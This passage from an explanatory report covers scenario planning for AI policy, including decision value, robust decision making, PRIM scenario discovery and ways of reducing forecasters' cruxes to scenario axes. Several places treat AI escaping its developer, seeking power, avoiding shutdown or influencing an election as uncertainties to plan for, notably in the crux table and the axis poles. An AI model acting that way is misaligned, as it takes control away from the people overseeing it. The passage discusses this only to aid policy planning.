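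The AI Futures Project took a similar approach in August 2026. It used three methods to estimate how capable an Automated Coder would have to be, extrapolating from time horizons, coding speed-up or the leading AI company's revenue. Each author weighted the methods, and the model combined the results. All three methods produced similar dates, so the choice among them would have had a low index. Kokotajlo took this agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident.

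It is only a modest reason, because the three methods feed into the same larger model and the same people chose the inputs. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. METR's much simpler model is a better check, and its author concluded that the AI Futures Model's results were fairly robust to simplification. However, METR's model borrows from the larger one, so the two could share mistakes. Planners who want to score structure fairly should include at least one model from someone who expects slow progress.

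### Different outputs, different rankings

Even when the model's structure and input ranges are settled, the ranking depends on which output is measured. In Davidson's model, a larger gap between AI that can do 20 per cent of tasks and AGI makes the takeoff slower. But if the training requirement for AGI stays the same, a larger gap also makes AGI arrive sooner, because partly capable AI appears earlier and speeds up research. A planner who labelled one end of this axis "fast AI" would have to say whether that meant an early arrival or a short takeoff.

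Physical bottlenecks also matter more for some outputs than for others. Davidson's "wild guess" is that if unlimited AI did all cognitive work but the world had no additional machines or equipment, economic output would rise about sixfold and research on computer hardware would speed up about a hundredfold. A finance ministry concerned with economic output would therefore have good reason to consider an axis about factories and equipment, while a ministry interested in the speed of chip research might leave it out.

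None of these models outputs exactly what a ministry worried about catastrophe needs. Davidson's model can't predict whether an AI system will deceive people or try to kill them, but his *Takeoff speeds report* argues that takeoff speed is still relevant, because a faster takeoff leaves less time to respond to warnings and makes it easier for one developer to get far ahead. Planners can rank inputs by their effect on takeoff speed, but should then check the top-ranked ones against experts' conditional forecasts of catastrophe.

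A model also can't rank an uncertainty it leaves out. Davidson's model assumes that people put AI to use as soon as it is worthwhile, so the lag between capability and effect, which divided the forecasters in November 2026, would score zero. *GATE* assumes that a single benevolent planner decides how much to invest, so it can't show whether competition between AI companies matters. Before discarding a low-scoring crux, planners should check that the model includes it. If it doesn't, they can sometimes include it easily, for example by adding a range of adoption times to the model's date for capable AI and recalculating the indices.

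## Finding the uncertainties that change a decision

An uncertainty can have a large effect on when advanced AI arrives without affecting what a ministry should do. To find the uncertainties that would change the ministry's choice, planners have to include its options in the analysis. If the ministry trusts a set of probabilities, planners can calculate how much resolving each uncertainty would improve its decision. If its advisers can't agree on probabilities, planners can test a policy in many simulated futures and look for what the futures where it fails have in common.

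### What an answer is worth

The decision value of a question is how much better a ministry can expect to do by choosing after it learns the answer than by making its best choice now. Unlike the value of information (VOI), decision value excludes changes in a forecast that wouldn't alter the choice.

Suppose a ministry can require AI developers to hold a licence. Licensing costs 5 units (perhaps billions of pounds) and halves the risk of an accident that would cost 100 units. If the risk without licensing is *p*, licensing saves 50*p* on average, so it is worth the cost when *p* is above 10 per cent. The ministry puts *p* at 20 per cent. It can expect to lose 20 units without licensing and 5 + 10 = 15 units with it, so if it had to choose today, it would require licences.

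| | Crux 1 | Crux 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk after each answer | 12% or 28%, with even chances | 8% (one chance in five) or 23% |
| VOI, as a share of the maximum | 4.1% | 2.6% |
| Best choice after each answer | License / license | Don't license / license |
| Decision value | 0 | 0.2 units |

The ministry would learn more about the risk from Crux 1, but either answer would leave the risk above 10 per cent, so the ministry would license anyway. Crux 2 could bring the risk down to 8 per cent. Licensing would then cost 5 units and save only 4, so the ministry would gain 1 unit by dropping it. This has a one-in-five chance of happening, which gives Crux 2 a decision value of 0.2 units. Ranking the cruxes by VOI would therefore put them in the wrong order for this ministry.

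The ministry shouldn't spend more than 0.2 units on answering crux 2, counting any harm from waiting. The answer is worth nothing if it comes after the ministry has committed to the scheme and can't cancel it.

These values are sensitive to the cost of the policy, because an answer is worth most when the choice is a close one.

| Cost of licensing | Licensing pays above | Value of crux 1 | Value of crux 2 |
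|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 10% risk | 0 | 0.2 |
| 7 units | 14% risk | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 10 units | 20% risk | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 15 units | 30% risk | 0 | 0 |

At a cost of 10 units, the ministry has no preference between licensing and doing nothing, and crux 1 becomes the more useful one to investigate. At 15 units, no answer to either crux would lead the ministry to license. Governments rarely know what a new regulation will cost to within a factor of two, so planners should repeat the calculation for a range of costs before they discard a crux.

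The most valuable question may be whether licensing works, rather than how large the risk is. Suppose licensing halves the risk only on average, with an even chance that it prevents the accident completely and an even chance that it does nothing. A ministry that could find out which was true would license in the first case and expect to lose 5 units. In the second it wouldn't license, and would expect to lose 20. The average is 12.5 units, which is 2.5 less than it would expect to lose without knowing, so the answer is worth over ten times as much as crux 2. Learning whether licensing works has no VOI for the question of how dangerous AI would be without it, and an interviewer who asked experts only what would change their forecast of an accident would probably never hear about it. The ministry that couldn't be sure of staffing its testing laboratory faced the same kind of uncertainty.

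So far I have assumed that the ministry has one forecast. Suppose instead that its advisers are as far apart as the two camps were at the end of the adversarial collaboration, with one putting the chance of the accident at 20 per cent and the other at 0.12 per cent. They would disagree about whether to license and about what is worth finding out. Knowing for certain whether the accident was coming would be worth 4 units to the first adviser but only about 0.05 to the second.

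### Starting from the policy

In *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, Lempert (2021) calls the usual order of analysis "predict then act". Analysts first settle what the future will probably be like, then look for the best decision. If people can't agree on the forecast, the analysis may never reach the decision. In Lempert's alternative, "agree on decisions", analysts start with a proposed policy and look for the futures in which it would fail.

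Robust decision making (RDM), developed at the RAND Corporation, puts this into practice. A robust policy does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* describes a loop in which analysts propose a policy, find clusters of futures where it does badly, and weigh ways to protect it against them. They can then improve the policy and test it again. The clusters can also serve as scenarios, so the method is relevant to someone choosing axes.

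Scenario discovery finds the clusters. It requires a model that calculates how well the policy does, given a value for each uncertain input. The analyst sets a range for each input, draws hundreds or thousands of combinations from across the ranges, runs the model on each, and marks the runs in which the policy fails. An algorithm then searches for a short description of the failures.

The advisers at 20 and 0.12 per cent can both accept this exercise, because they only have to agree that the ranges are wide enough to include what each expects.

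### Finding the box

Most analysts use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), an algorithm that searches for a "box", a set of upper or lower limits on a few of the inputs. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) describes how it works.

1. PRIM begins with a box that contains every future.
2. It tries cutting a thin slice, such as a tenth of the futures, from the top or bottom of each input's range. It keeps the cut that most improves the remaining box, for example by raising the share of failures in it.
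3. It repeats this many times, producing a series of smaller and purer boxes. The algorithm is "patient" because each cut is small, so one bad cut does little damage.
4. It tries pasting thin slices back on, in case it has cut too far.
5. The analyst looks through the series and picks a box.

Suppose the ministry's analysts run the licensing policy through 1,000 invented futures and it fails in 200. The first cut might remove 100 futures in which AI improves very slowly, only four of which are failures. This raises the share of failures in the box from 20 per cent to 21.8 per cent (196 of 900). After many more cuts, the analysts choose a box of 220 futures that contains 165 of the failures. Its two limits are that AI's abilities double in less than eight months and that more than 30 per cent of advanced models come from outside the country.

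Two numbers measure how good the box is.

coverage = failures in the box ÷ all failures = 165 ÷ 200 = 82.5%

density = failures in the box ÷ all futures in the box = 165 ÷ 220 = 75%

If coverage is low, the policy often fails for reasons the box doesn't describe, and if density is low, the policy often succeeds under the conditions it does describe. A larger box usually has higher coverage and lower density. Here, 35 of the 780 futures outside the box (4.5 per cent) are failures, so the two limits separate failures from successes well.

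The third test is ease of understanding, since adding limits can improve both numbers but make the box harder to explain. Ter Horst and colleagues cite advice to use at most three or four boxes, each built around two or three uncertainties. A normal scenario set is about the same size. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) used experiments and interviews to study how well such scenarios serve decision-makers.

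The variables that the box limits become the axes, which here are the speed of AI progress and the share of advanced models that come from abroad. The limits also show where to put the poles of each axis, which a workshop has to guess. A scenario in which AI's abilities double every three months and one in which they double every six would both be on the same side of the eight-month limit, so the licensing policy would face much the same problem in each.

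The analysts spread the 1,000 futures across the ranges to explore them and didn't claim that the futures were equally likely. A density of 75 per cent therefore doesn't mean that licensing has a 75 per cent chance of failing under these conditions.

### A box from real data

Ben Bryant and Robert Lempert published one of the first detailed examples in 2010, using a model of renewable energy. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the free software package EMA Workbench, repeats the analysis on their data. The model had nine uncertain inputs. Of its 882 runs, 89 were cases of interest, the equivalent of the failures above.

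PRIM's purest box held 45 runs, and every one was a case of interest. But it had limits on six inputs and missed half of the cases. Following Bryant and Lempert, the tutorial chose a larger box from earlier in the series. It held 87 runs, of which 67 were cases of interest, so its coverage was 75 per cent and its density 77 per cent. This box had only four limits, and one of those turned out to be doubtful. Without it, the box had these three:

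| Input | Range tested | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Total supply of biomass (plant material for energy) | 450 to 998 | Below 756 |
| Price of a fallback supply of biomass | 90 to 200 | Above 150 |
| Response of demand to price (elasticity) | −0.80 to −0.20 | Weaker than −0.42 |

Removing the fourth limit added eight runs to the box, one of them a case of interest. Coverage rose slightly, to 76 per cent, and density fell to 72 per cent. The loss of density is small, and the scenario now fits into one sentence: biomass is scarce, the fallback is expensive, and demand falls only slightly when prices rise. The scenario leaves out the other six inputs, including the cost of making fuel from plant fibre.

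PRIM then searched the remaining 787 runs for a second box but found none good enough, so 21 of the 89 cases had no simple explanation. A planner should tell the client about unexplained cases like these, because a policy can also fail in ways that no simple scenario describes.

### From a box to a choice

Knowing when a policy fails doesn't settle whether to adopt it, since those conditions may be very unlikely. Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*, show how to reintroduce probability at the end of the analysis. They studied whether the Port of Los Angeles should protect a container terminal against extreme floods the next time it rebuilt the terminal. High-voltage cables there run 2.8 metres above average sea level, and the highest water in a century of records was about 1.5 metres above average.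 Protection would add 1 per cent to the cost of the rebuild, but would cost much more if the port added it later.

The researchers first sorted the inputs by how well anyone understood them. They gave the ordinary rise in sea level a probability distribution based on past measurements. They used only a range for other inputs because they thought a single distribution would be misleading.

| Poorly understood input | Range |
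|---|---|
| Extra sea-level rise from melting ice | 0 to 30 mm a year |
| Year in which the extra rise begins | 2010 to 2100 |
| Spread of short-term water levels | Today's, up to 10% wider |
| Lifetime of the terminal | 30 to 100 years |
| Yearly chance of flooding that the port would tolerate | 5% to 50% |

They drew 500 combinations from these ranges and marked those in which protection would pay for itself. Next they asked how likely such futures would have to be to justify the spending, and only then consulted the disputed science on melting ice.

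Their cost formula shows how this works. If flooding becomes intolerable *t* years into a terminal's life of *L* years, the port has to rebuild early and loses the value the terminal had left. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year,

loss, as a share of the price of the rebuild = (*L* − *t*)/*L* × e^(−0.05*t*)

If a terminal built to last 80 years starts to flood intolerably after 30, the present value of the loss is 14 per cent of the terminal's price. Protection costs 1 per cent of the price, so it is worth buying if the port thinks the chance of such flooding is more than about 7 per cent. If the flooding would start after 60 years, the present value of the loss is only 1.2 per cent of the price, and the port would need to be about 80 per cent sure of the flooding to justify buying protection.

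Two experts who disagree about ice sheets can use the 7 per cent threshold without agreeing on a forecast. If their estimates are 10 and 40 per cent, both justify protecting the terminal, and the experts don't need to settle their disagreement. If the estimates are 3 and 15 per cent, the port's decision depends on which one it uses, so the speed of melting belongs on an axis.

Sriver and colleagues also ran a conventional analysis that assigned probabilities to everything and reached similar recommendations, so their method didn't lead to a better choice in this case. Its advantage was that the port could see which of the scientists' disputed judgements the choice depended on.

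Sorting the inputs would be just as useful for AI. Sriver and colleagues point out that treating a well-understood quantity as unknown only wastes computing time, while treating an unknown one as well understood can produce a policy that fails in futures nobody examined. Past hiring records could support a probability distribution for the time a government department takes to hire 50 engineers, but an AI system's tendency to resist shutdown in 2035 should probably have only a range.

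### What researchers have done for AI policy

Sytsma (2025) applied RDM to the economics of AI in the RAND report *Managing AI's Economic Future*, testing 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation in thousands of simulated futures. The model distinguishes horizontal automation, in which machines take over tasks from people, from vertical automation, in which machines get better at tasks they already do. The futures varied in factors such as the rate of automation and how much tasks depend on one another, and Sytsma judged each package by the growth of income and inequality.

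All the best packages included strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever the objective. A government deciding only on those incentives would hardly need scenarios. But whether it should also encourage horizontal automation depended mainly on how hard it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads through the economy by itself.

Those two factors could be the axes of a two-by-two matrix, because a finance ministry would act differently at either end of each. The second factor is also close to the lag between capability and effect. But the result comes from a single economic model, and a model that measures success by income and inequality can't show what would make a safety policy fail.

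In an older RAND project, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared 500 scenarios for introducing self-driving cars (*Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*). They found that allowing the cars once they were just better than human drivers, instead of waiting until they were nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years (*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*).

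No published study seems to apply scenario discovery to policies meant to prevent an AI catastrophe, though there are calls for something similar. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios and linking them to strategic choices. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' safety policies should face RDM-style stress tests, because these policies concentrate on prevention and contain little about what happens when it fails. One of Mengesha's examples is a model that escapes from its developer but can't improve itself, a case for which the policies have no clear trigger or response.

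Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies and government agencies would file plans for a set of scenarios. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do, and what resources it had set aside. The registry is meant to help organisations coordinate, but it would also help modellers, because these plans, unlike a promise to "respond appropriately", would be specific enough to simulate.

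### An illustration for AI licensing

The following sketch is invented and much simpler than a real study, but it shows the parts a study of AI licensing would need.

- **Policy.** Licensed developers must tell the government as soon as a model gains a dangerous ability, such as being able to break into hospital networks. The government then starts to prepare defences.
- **Uncertain inputs.** The ability first appears between 2027 and 2035. Unlicensed developers match it after a lead of 0 to 24 months. Defences take 0 to 12 months to prepare.
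- **Model.** Unlicensed developers gain the ability at the date of first appearance plus the lead. Defences are ready at the date of first appearance plus the preparation time.
- **Failure.** Unlicensed developers have the ability before the defences are ready.

If analysts spread the futures evenly over these ranges, the policy fails in 25 per cent of them. A good box contains the futures with a lead of less than nine months and a preparation time of more than three months. It captures 87.5 per cent of the failures (its coverage), and the policy fails in 78 per cent of the futures inside it (its density).

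In this model, the date on which the ability first appears makes no difference to whether licensing works, because it is in both sums and cancels out. Forecasters argue constantly about how soon dangerous AI will arrive, and it would be an obvious choice of axis in a workshop. But a government that wanted to improve the policy would do better to study how quickly rivals copy a leading model and how quickly hospitals can update their software.

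The box is only an approximation, because the policy fails whenever the lead is shorter than the preparation time. On a graph of the two inputs, that boundary is a diagonal line, and a box has only horizontal and vertical sides. Ter Horst and colleagues list slanted and curved boundaries among the shapes PRIM is likely to handle poorly. One variant rotates the data first, but its boxes then set limits on combinations of inputs, which are harder to explain than limits on single inputs.

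Analysts can instead give PRIM a few meaningful combinations as extra inputs. Here, "lead minus preparation time" would separate successes from failures perfectly, but it would make a poor axis because it only restates what counts as failure. The lead and the preparation time are better axes, as long as the scenario writers check which side of the diagonal each scenario is on.

### Models that nobody trusts

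Port planners can use tide records and a fairly well-understood model of how water floods a building. Nobody has a comparable model of how governments, companies and advanced AI systems will affect one another, so a sceptic could argue that running a bad model a thousand times is no better than running it once.

Lempert's reply distinguishes predictive models, which have to be accurate enough to stand in for the real world, from exploratory models, which work out what would follow from many different assumptions without favouring any of them. The licensing sketch shows that a short lead combined with slow defences would defeat the policy, but it doesn't predict when a dangerous ability will appear. Someone who doubts the result can point to the assumption they reject.

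An exploratory model can also be simple. Lempert describes a study of the Sacramento region's transport plan, which aimed to improve mobility and fairness while cutting emissions by 2035. The analysts used a simple model fitted to the regional agency's detailed one. The conditions that best separated success from failure were the fuel efficiency of cars and how strongly driving responded to its cost and to economic growth. Planners could use the AI forecasting models similarly, by taking a range of arrival dates from them and adding a few equations for the policy.

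This reply deals well with uncertain numbers but less well with mechanisms the model leaves out. For example, the sketch does not include the possibility that a licensed company hides a dangerous ability from the government, so none of its futures can fail for that reason.

One remedy is to think through the policy in prose before building the model. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends trying to write a plausible scenario in which a proposal makes the world better, and argues that many proposals run into difficulties at this step. Someone writing a scenario about licensing would have to explain why a company under commercial pressure would report its own model. The analysts could then add the chance of concealment to the inputs.

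Another remedy is to use rival models. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, treats using multiple models as a main feature of this family of methods. Suppose one group of experts believes fast AI progress shortens the lead because followers can copy each advance, while another believes it lengthens the lead because the front-runner uses its own AI to pull away. Analysts can build both models and search each for boxes. Limits that appear in both are the safest axes.

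Planners should be careful about searching only the combined runs. Licensing fails when progress is fast in the first version and when it is slow in the second. In the combined runs these effects could cancel out, and PRIM might put no limit on speed even though speed matters in both versions. If searching each version separately gives different boxes, planners can treat the disagreement about copying as a crux, as they would a disputed arrow on a map.

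### What counts as failure

Somebody has to decide when a policy has failed, and a different definition can produce a different box. In the licensing example with a cost of 5 units, suppose the ministry says that licensing fails if the expected total cost, including accidents, is more than 20 units. Licensing then fails when the risk is above 30 per cent. If the ministry instead says that licensing fails when it would have done better without it, the failures are at the opposite end of the range, where the risk is below 10 per cent.

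The second definition uses regret, which is the difference between a policy's result and that of the best available policy in the same future. If the risk is 60 per cent, licensing has an expected loss of 35 units, which is bad, but the expected loss from doing nothing is 60, so the ministry's regret is zero. If the risk is 8 per cent, the expected loss is 9 units with licensing and 8 with doing nothing, so the regret is 1 unit.

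Regret is normally the better measure for planners who want axes that separate decisions. An absolute threshold identifies bad futures, including many in which no option would have helped. That is useful if the ministry is looking for new options, because it shows where all the present ones are inadequate.

Planners should also try several thresholds. In the licensing sketch, suppose the government can tolerate a gap of up to three months before the defences are ready. Failures drop from 25 to 14 per cent of futures, and the limits of the box move to a lead of less than about seven months and a preparation time of more than about five months. The box still limits the same two inputs, so the axes would stay the same and only the poles might have to move.

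Sytsma found that many combinations of policies could achieve moderate growth, but as the target rose towards growth that would transform the economy, success required increasingly specific technological conditions. A planner with a higher target would therefore have more conditions to worry about.

Combining several goals into one score makes the choice of threshold even harder to see. Uncertain Futures, an online guide to such methods, notes that analysts have avoided this by running scenario discovery separately for each goal. For AI licensing, they could search once for futures in which accidents remain too frequent, and again for futures in which small companies give up. If both searches find the same limit, it makes a strong axis. If they don't, the ministry has to say which failure worries it more, and should do so before seeing the boxes.

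### Boxes that move

A box can also reflect chance patterns in the data. With nine inputs and only 89 cases of interest, an algorithm that tries hundreds of cuts will sometimes find one. The tutorial ran the two standard tests for this problem on the renewable energy data.

The resampling test repeats PRIM on random samples of the runs and counts how often each limit reappears. The other test estimates how likely a limit is to look this useful by chance.

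| Input | Limit came back in | Likelihood of arising by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Total biomass | 10 of 10 samples | Below 0.001% |
| Fallback price | 10 of 10 | Below 0.001% |
| Response of demand | 10 of 10 | Below 0.001% |
| Cost of fuel from plant fibre | 9 of 10 | 16% |
| Yield of fuel from plant fibre | 2 of 10 | Not in the box |

The first three limits pass easily. The tests disagree on the fourth, which reappeared in nine out of ten samples but could quite easily be a coincidence, and the tutorial dropped it. It's worth running both tests, since a limit can keep reappearing simply because the samples share most of their runs.

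As a stricter check, the tutorial also tried a different algorithm, a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data in two. Its best box used only the fallback price and the response of demand, and covered 61 per cent of the cases with a density of 64 per cent. Its price limit was 148, almost the same as PRIM's 150. A planner who could keep only two axes from this study should therefore choose those two. Newer algorithms won't necessarily do better. When ter Horst and colleagues tested one that can draw slanted boundaries, it didn't outperform the established methods.

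These tests don't check the ranges, which people choose before the first run. In the licensing sketch, extending the longest possible lead from 24 to 48 months halves the share of futures that fail but doesn't move the box. Extending the longest preparation time from 12 to 24 months doubles both limits, to a lead of less than 18 months and a preparation time of more than six months. A planner should rerun the search with wider ranges and treat any limit that moves a lot as only a rough guide to where the poles should go. If the same inputs keep appearing, the choice of axis is more reliable than the exact limit.

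## Reducing the ranked list to a few axes

Scenario discovery gives planners their axes directly, but only if they have a model of the policy. Most planners will have a ranked list of questions instead, and the top two won't necessarily make good axes. Some questions are about people's opinions, several may measure the same thing, and a high score doesn't show that a decision depends on the answer. Planners can reduce the list in six steps.

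1. Remove questions about what people think.
2. Name the variable that each remaining question measures.
3. Merge questions that measure the same variable.
4. Drop variables that wouldn't change the decision.
5. Set the poles.
6. Decide how many axes to keep.

Rosenberg and colleagues did not turn their 2023 questions into axes, so applying these steps to them is only an illustration. The illustration starts with each group's top five questions for 2030 by value of information (VOI) and adds an eleventh, whether AI would create and deploy new AI software by itself, because only the METR question was the best convergent crux for more pairs.

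### From questions to variables

The scores are percentages of the maximum VOI.

| Question for 2030 | Concerned / sceptics | Variable |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their forecasts | 2.43 / 0.00 | None |
| Superforecasters put extinction risk at 5% or more | 0.43 / 1.15 | None |
| Superforecasters expect a technology that could cause extinction | 0.00 / 0.45 | Lethal technology |
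| Most people who have studied it accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51 / 0.01 | Difficulty of alignment |
| METR finds dangerous abilities (hour-long version) | 1.35 / 0.90 | What AI can do without people |
| METR finds dangerous abilities (ten-minute version) | 1.74 / 0.05 | What AI can do without people |
| AI creates and deploys new AI | 0.40 / 0.03 | What AI can do without people |
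| Developers try to shut down a power-seeking system | 0.38 / 0.04 | Whether AI seeks power |
| AI deliberately influences an election | 0.09 / 0.03 | Whether AI seeks power |
| Two major powers fight a declared war | 2.04 / 0.00 | Relations between major powers |
| The US and China join a body that promotes AI safety | 0.71 / 0.03 | Relations between major powers |

The first two questions describe a change of mind, not a state of the world. The next two are also about opinions, but on a subject specific enough to turn into a variable. Their scores don't carry over to the new wording, because the sceptics' 0.45 per cent is for learning what superforecasters expect, and learning that a lethal technology existed could score higher or lower.

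The two versions of the METR question ranked third and fourth on the concerned group's list, so a planner who kept the top four would have used two of those places on one question.

War and a joint safety body look like opposite ends of one variable, and the forecasts are consistent with this. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 40 per cent after a war and 17 per cent after the creation of the body. The sceptics' medians were 0.20 and 0.10 per cent. Alignment difficulty is mainly a cause of power-seeking, so the illustration keeps only power-seeking.

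### One variable or two

The questions about dangerous abilities, AI creating AI, and the shutdown of a power-seeking system are harder to sort. All three concern AI escaping human control, but they can have different answers. One sceptic pointed out that an AI could meet METR's criteria without being able to improve itself. An AI that wrote excellent AI software might also have no way to pay for computers or avoid being switched off. The shutdown question concerns what AI tries to do as well as what it can do.

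The overlap matters because planners can't simply add up the scores. Suppose cruxes A and B are copies of each other, worth 4 per cent each, and C is independent of A and worth 3 per cent. The value of a pair is

value of A and C = value of A + value of C once A is known

B is a copy of A, so it adds nothing once A is known, and the two top scorers together are worth only 4 per cent. C shares no information with A, so it adds at least its full 3 per cent, and A and C together are worth at least 7 per cent. They could be worth more if the effect of one depends on the other, as with hard alignment and a usable warning on the invented map.

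Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask for forecasts conditional on more than one crux, so their data can't show the combined value of any pair. That value could be as low as the higher of the two individual scores, or it could exceed their sum.

Two extra forecasts per pair would settle this for each person:

- If the first event happens, how likely is the second?
- If both happen, how likely is a catastrophe?

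The remaining combinations can be calculated from the forecasts for each crux alone. For example, two hypothetical advisers each give catastrophe a 20 per cent chance. Each also sees a 25 per cent chance that METR will find dangerous abilities and a 25 per cent chance that AI will create new AI. Learning that either event had happened would raise their forecast of catastrophe to 35 per cent, so each crux scores 4.3 per cent with both advisers.

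| | Chance of the second event if the first happens | Catastrophe if both happen | Value of both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 90% | 36% | 4.6% |
| Second adviser | 25% | 60% | 8.9% |

The first adviser treats the two questions as nearly the same, so a planner could merge them, but the second treats them as separate variables. The planner could not have seen this difference in the original forecasts.

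Planners should wait until they have a shortlist to ask these extra questions. The 37 questions in the adversarial collaboration form 666 pairs, which would require 1,332 extra forecasts from each person. A shortlist of five variables forms ten pairs and requires only 20. Planners can first look for likely overlaps in the forecasts they already have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data include each participant's conditional forecasts, so an analyst could check whether the same people found two questions informative. That would be weak evidence of overlap, since a person can find two questions informative for different reasons.

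The illustration merges the METR question with AI creating AI, because either ability would weaken a developer's control over its system. It keeps power-seeking separate, because an obedient AI and a power-seeking one call for different precautions even if they have the same abilities. Another analyst could reasonably combine all three into one "loss of control" axis, because a tendency to seek power hardly matters in an AI that can do little alone. That would leave room for an axis on lethal technology, which the sceptics cared about more.

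### Checking the decision and setting the poles

Suppose a ministry must divide a budget among inspecting AI companies, testing AI systems, and protecting networks such as those hospitals use. This choice is specific enough to test the four remaining variables.

If AI can do a lot without people, a dangerous system could spread beyond the company that built it, so protecting networks becomes more important. If AI seeks power, the ministry needs to test the systems themselves. If it doesn't, the main danger comes from the people instructing it, which is a reason to inspect companies. If the major powers cooperate, inspections can reach foreign developers, but if they are hostile, the ministry must rely more on its own defences.

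Lethal technology would make any disaster worse, but it wouldn't obviously change how the ministry should divide this budget, so it isn't used as an axis here. A health ministry deciding whether to stockpile vaccines would probably keep it. These are quick judgements, and planners with enough numbers should calculate decision value instead.

Three axes remain, with poles set for 2036.

| Axis | One pole | Other pole |
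|---|---|---|
| What AI can do without people | AI does long tasks but needs people to correct it and run its hardware | AI can copy itself, pay for computing and build better versions |
| Whether AI seeks power | AI stays within its instructions | AI often tries to gain resources or avoid shutdown unprompted |
| Relations between major powers | Shared rules and joint inspections | No shared rules, and each side hides its most advanced systems |

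The third axis ends at hostile relations rather than the more extreme pole of war, because the median sceptic gave war only a 2 per cent chance by 2030 and it would dominate half the stories. The ministry can learn most of what it needs from hostile relations, and can test its plans against a war separately. The METR question is still useful as a signpost for the first axis.

### Keeping more variables

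Planners who want to keep more variables can discard the combinations that don't make sense, as the Government Office for Science did. This is called morphological analysis. Planners usually check two values at a time, because one impossible pair rules out every combination that contains it. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), which develops scenarios for the future of human technology, scored each pair from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency). Claude supplied arguments, but people made the final assessment.

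CFG used morphological analysis to build its AI scenarios. The team listed 25 variables that could change major decisions, then kept nine that were as causally independent as possible. It dropped public backlash because it is "upstream", meaning it matters mainly through its effects on other variables. It dropped job losses because they are "downstream" and depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. The team turned the nine variables into yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations. It discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. After expert feedback and further revision, CFG's *The future of AI* presented five scenarios.

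CFG considered an escalating AI race between the United States and China unrealistic unless AI had automated much of AI research. That rule alone removes 128 of the 512 combinations. The rule is debatable, because governments sometimes race to build a technology that doesn't exist yet. CFG acknowledged that people judge plausibility differently and asked its experts to look for plausible scenarios it had missed. Planners should publish the pairs they exclude so that readers can look for missed scenarios too.

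Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, applied the method on a larger scale.

1. They chose 14 dimensions, such as takeoff speed, race dynamics and international governance. Each had three or four possible conditions, which gave about 15 million combinations.
2. They surveyed people with varying expertise in AI safety and governance, and received 79 sets of ratings for how likely each condition was and 42 for its impact.
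3. They paired the conditions, removed inconsistent pairs, and averaged the two conditions' ratings.
4. They calculated correlations and looked for groups of closely connected conditions.
5. They used a clustering algorithm to sort 1,120 pairs into four groups, and developed a scenario from each.

In the mildest scenario, Balancing Act, AI develops slowly and in many places. In Accelerating Change, powerful companies move faster than institutions can manage. In Shadow Intelligent Networks, advanced abilities emerge from many connected systems. Emergence, the most severe, describes a sudden and centralised takeoff during an arms race.

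The fourth step could help planners find redundant axes. The network split into two communities, one leaning towards slow takeoff and widely distributed AI and the other towards fast takeoff and centralised AI. Like the MTAIR map, this suggests that takeoff speed and concentration aren't independent. But the correlations come from people's ratings, so they show which items people rated alike, not which events would make others more likely. For example, the correlation between when advanced AI arrives and what kind of organisation develops it was 0.993, far too high to be believable as a fact about the world.

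Averaging the ratings can also overstate how likely two conditions are to occur together. AGI had a likelihood rating of 0.51 and a competitive takeoff had 0.55, so the pair received 0.53. If these were probabilities, the chance of both happening could not be higher than 0.51 and might be much lower. Clustering by average ratings can group conditions into a scenario because they scored alike, even if they would not plausibly coexist.

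Keeping 14 dimensions doesn't remove the analyst's judgement either. *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk*, an earlier plan for the project, had 13 dimensions and 43 conditions. Users of the clustering method also choose how many groups it produces.

### Cross-impact balances

Checking pairs can miss a combination whose parts fit together two at a time but not all at once. Cross-impact balances address this by having experts score how strongly each value of one variable promotes or hinders each value of another, usually from −3 to +3. For each combination, planners add up the scores that each variable's possible values receive from the other variables, and keep the combination only if every variable has its highest-scoring value.

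Suppose AI rules can be strict or loose. Cooperation between the major powers adds 2 points towards strict rules, and hostility adds 2 towards loose rules. A major accident adds 3 points towards strict rules, and no major accident adds 1 towards loose rules. To keep this invented example simple, nothing affects the powers' relations or whether an accident happens.

| Relations | Major accident | Push towards strict rules | Result |
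|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | No | −2 − 1 = −3 | Loose |
| Hostile | Yes | −2 + 3 = +1 | Strict |
| Cooperative | No | +2 − 1 = +1 | Strict |
| Cooperative | Yes | +2 + 3 = +5 | Strict |

Only four of the eight combinations survive. The combination of strict rules, hostile relations and no accident is excluded. Every pair of values in it appears in the table, so a planner checking only pairs couldn't exclude it without also excluding a combination that works. The table also shows that the other two variables determine the rules, so the rules wouldn't make a good third axis.

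The method takes a lot of work, since experts would need to make about 2,000 judgements to apply it to Kilian and colleagues' 47 conditions. Changing one judgement by a single point can also change the results. For example, if an accident pushed towards strict rules by 2 points instead of 3, the second row would be a tie.

### Choosing a diverse set, and how many axes to keep

Three axes produce eight combinations. Planners can keep all three axes without writing eight scenarios by choosing a few combinations that differ from each other as much as possible. In the next table, any two scenarios differ on exactly two of the three axes.

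| | What AI can do without people | Does AI seek power? | Relations between major powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little | No | Hostile |
| 2 | Little | Yes | Cooperative |
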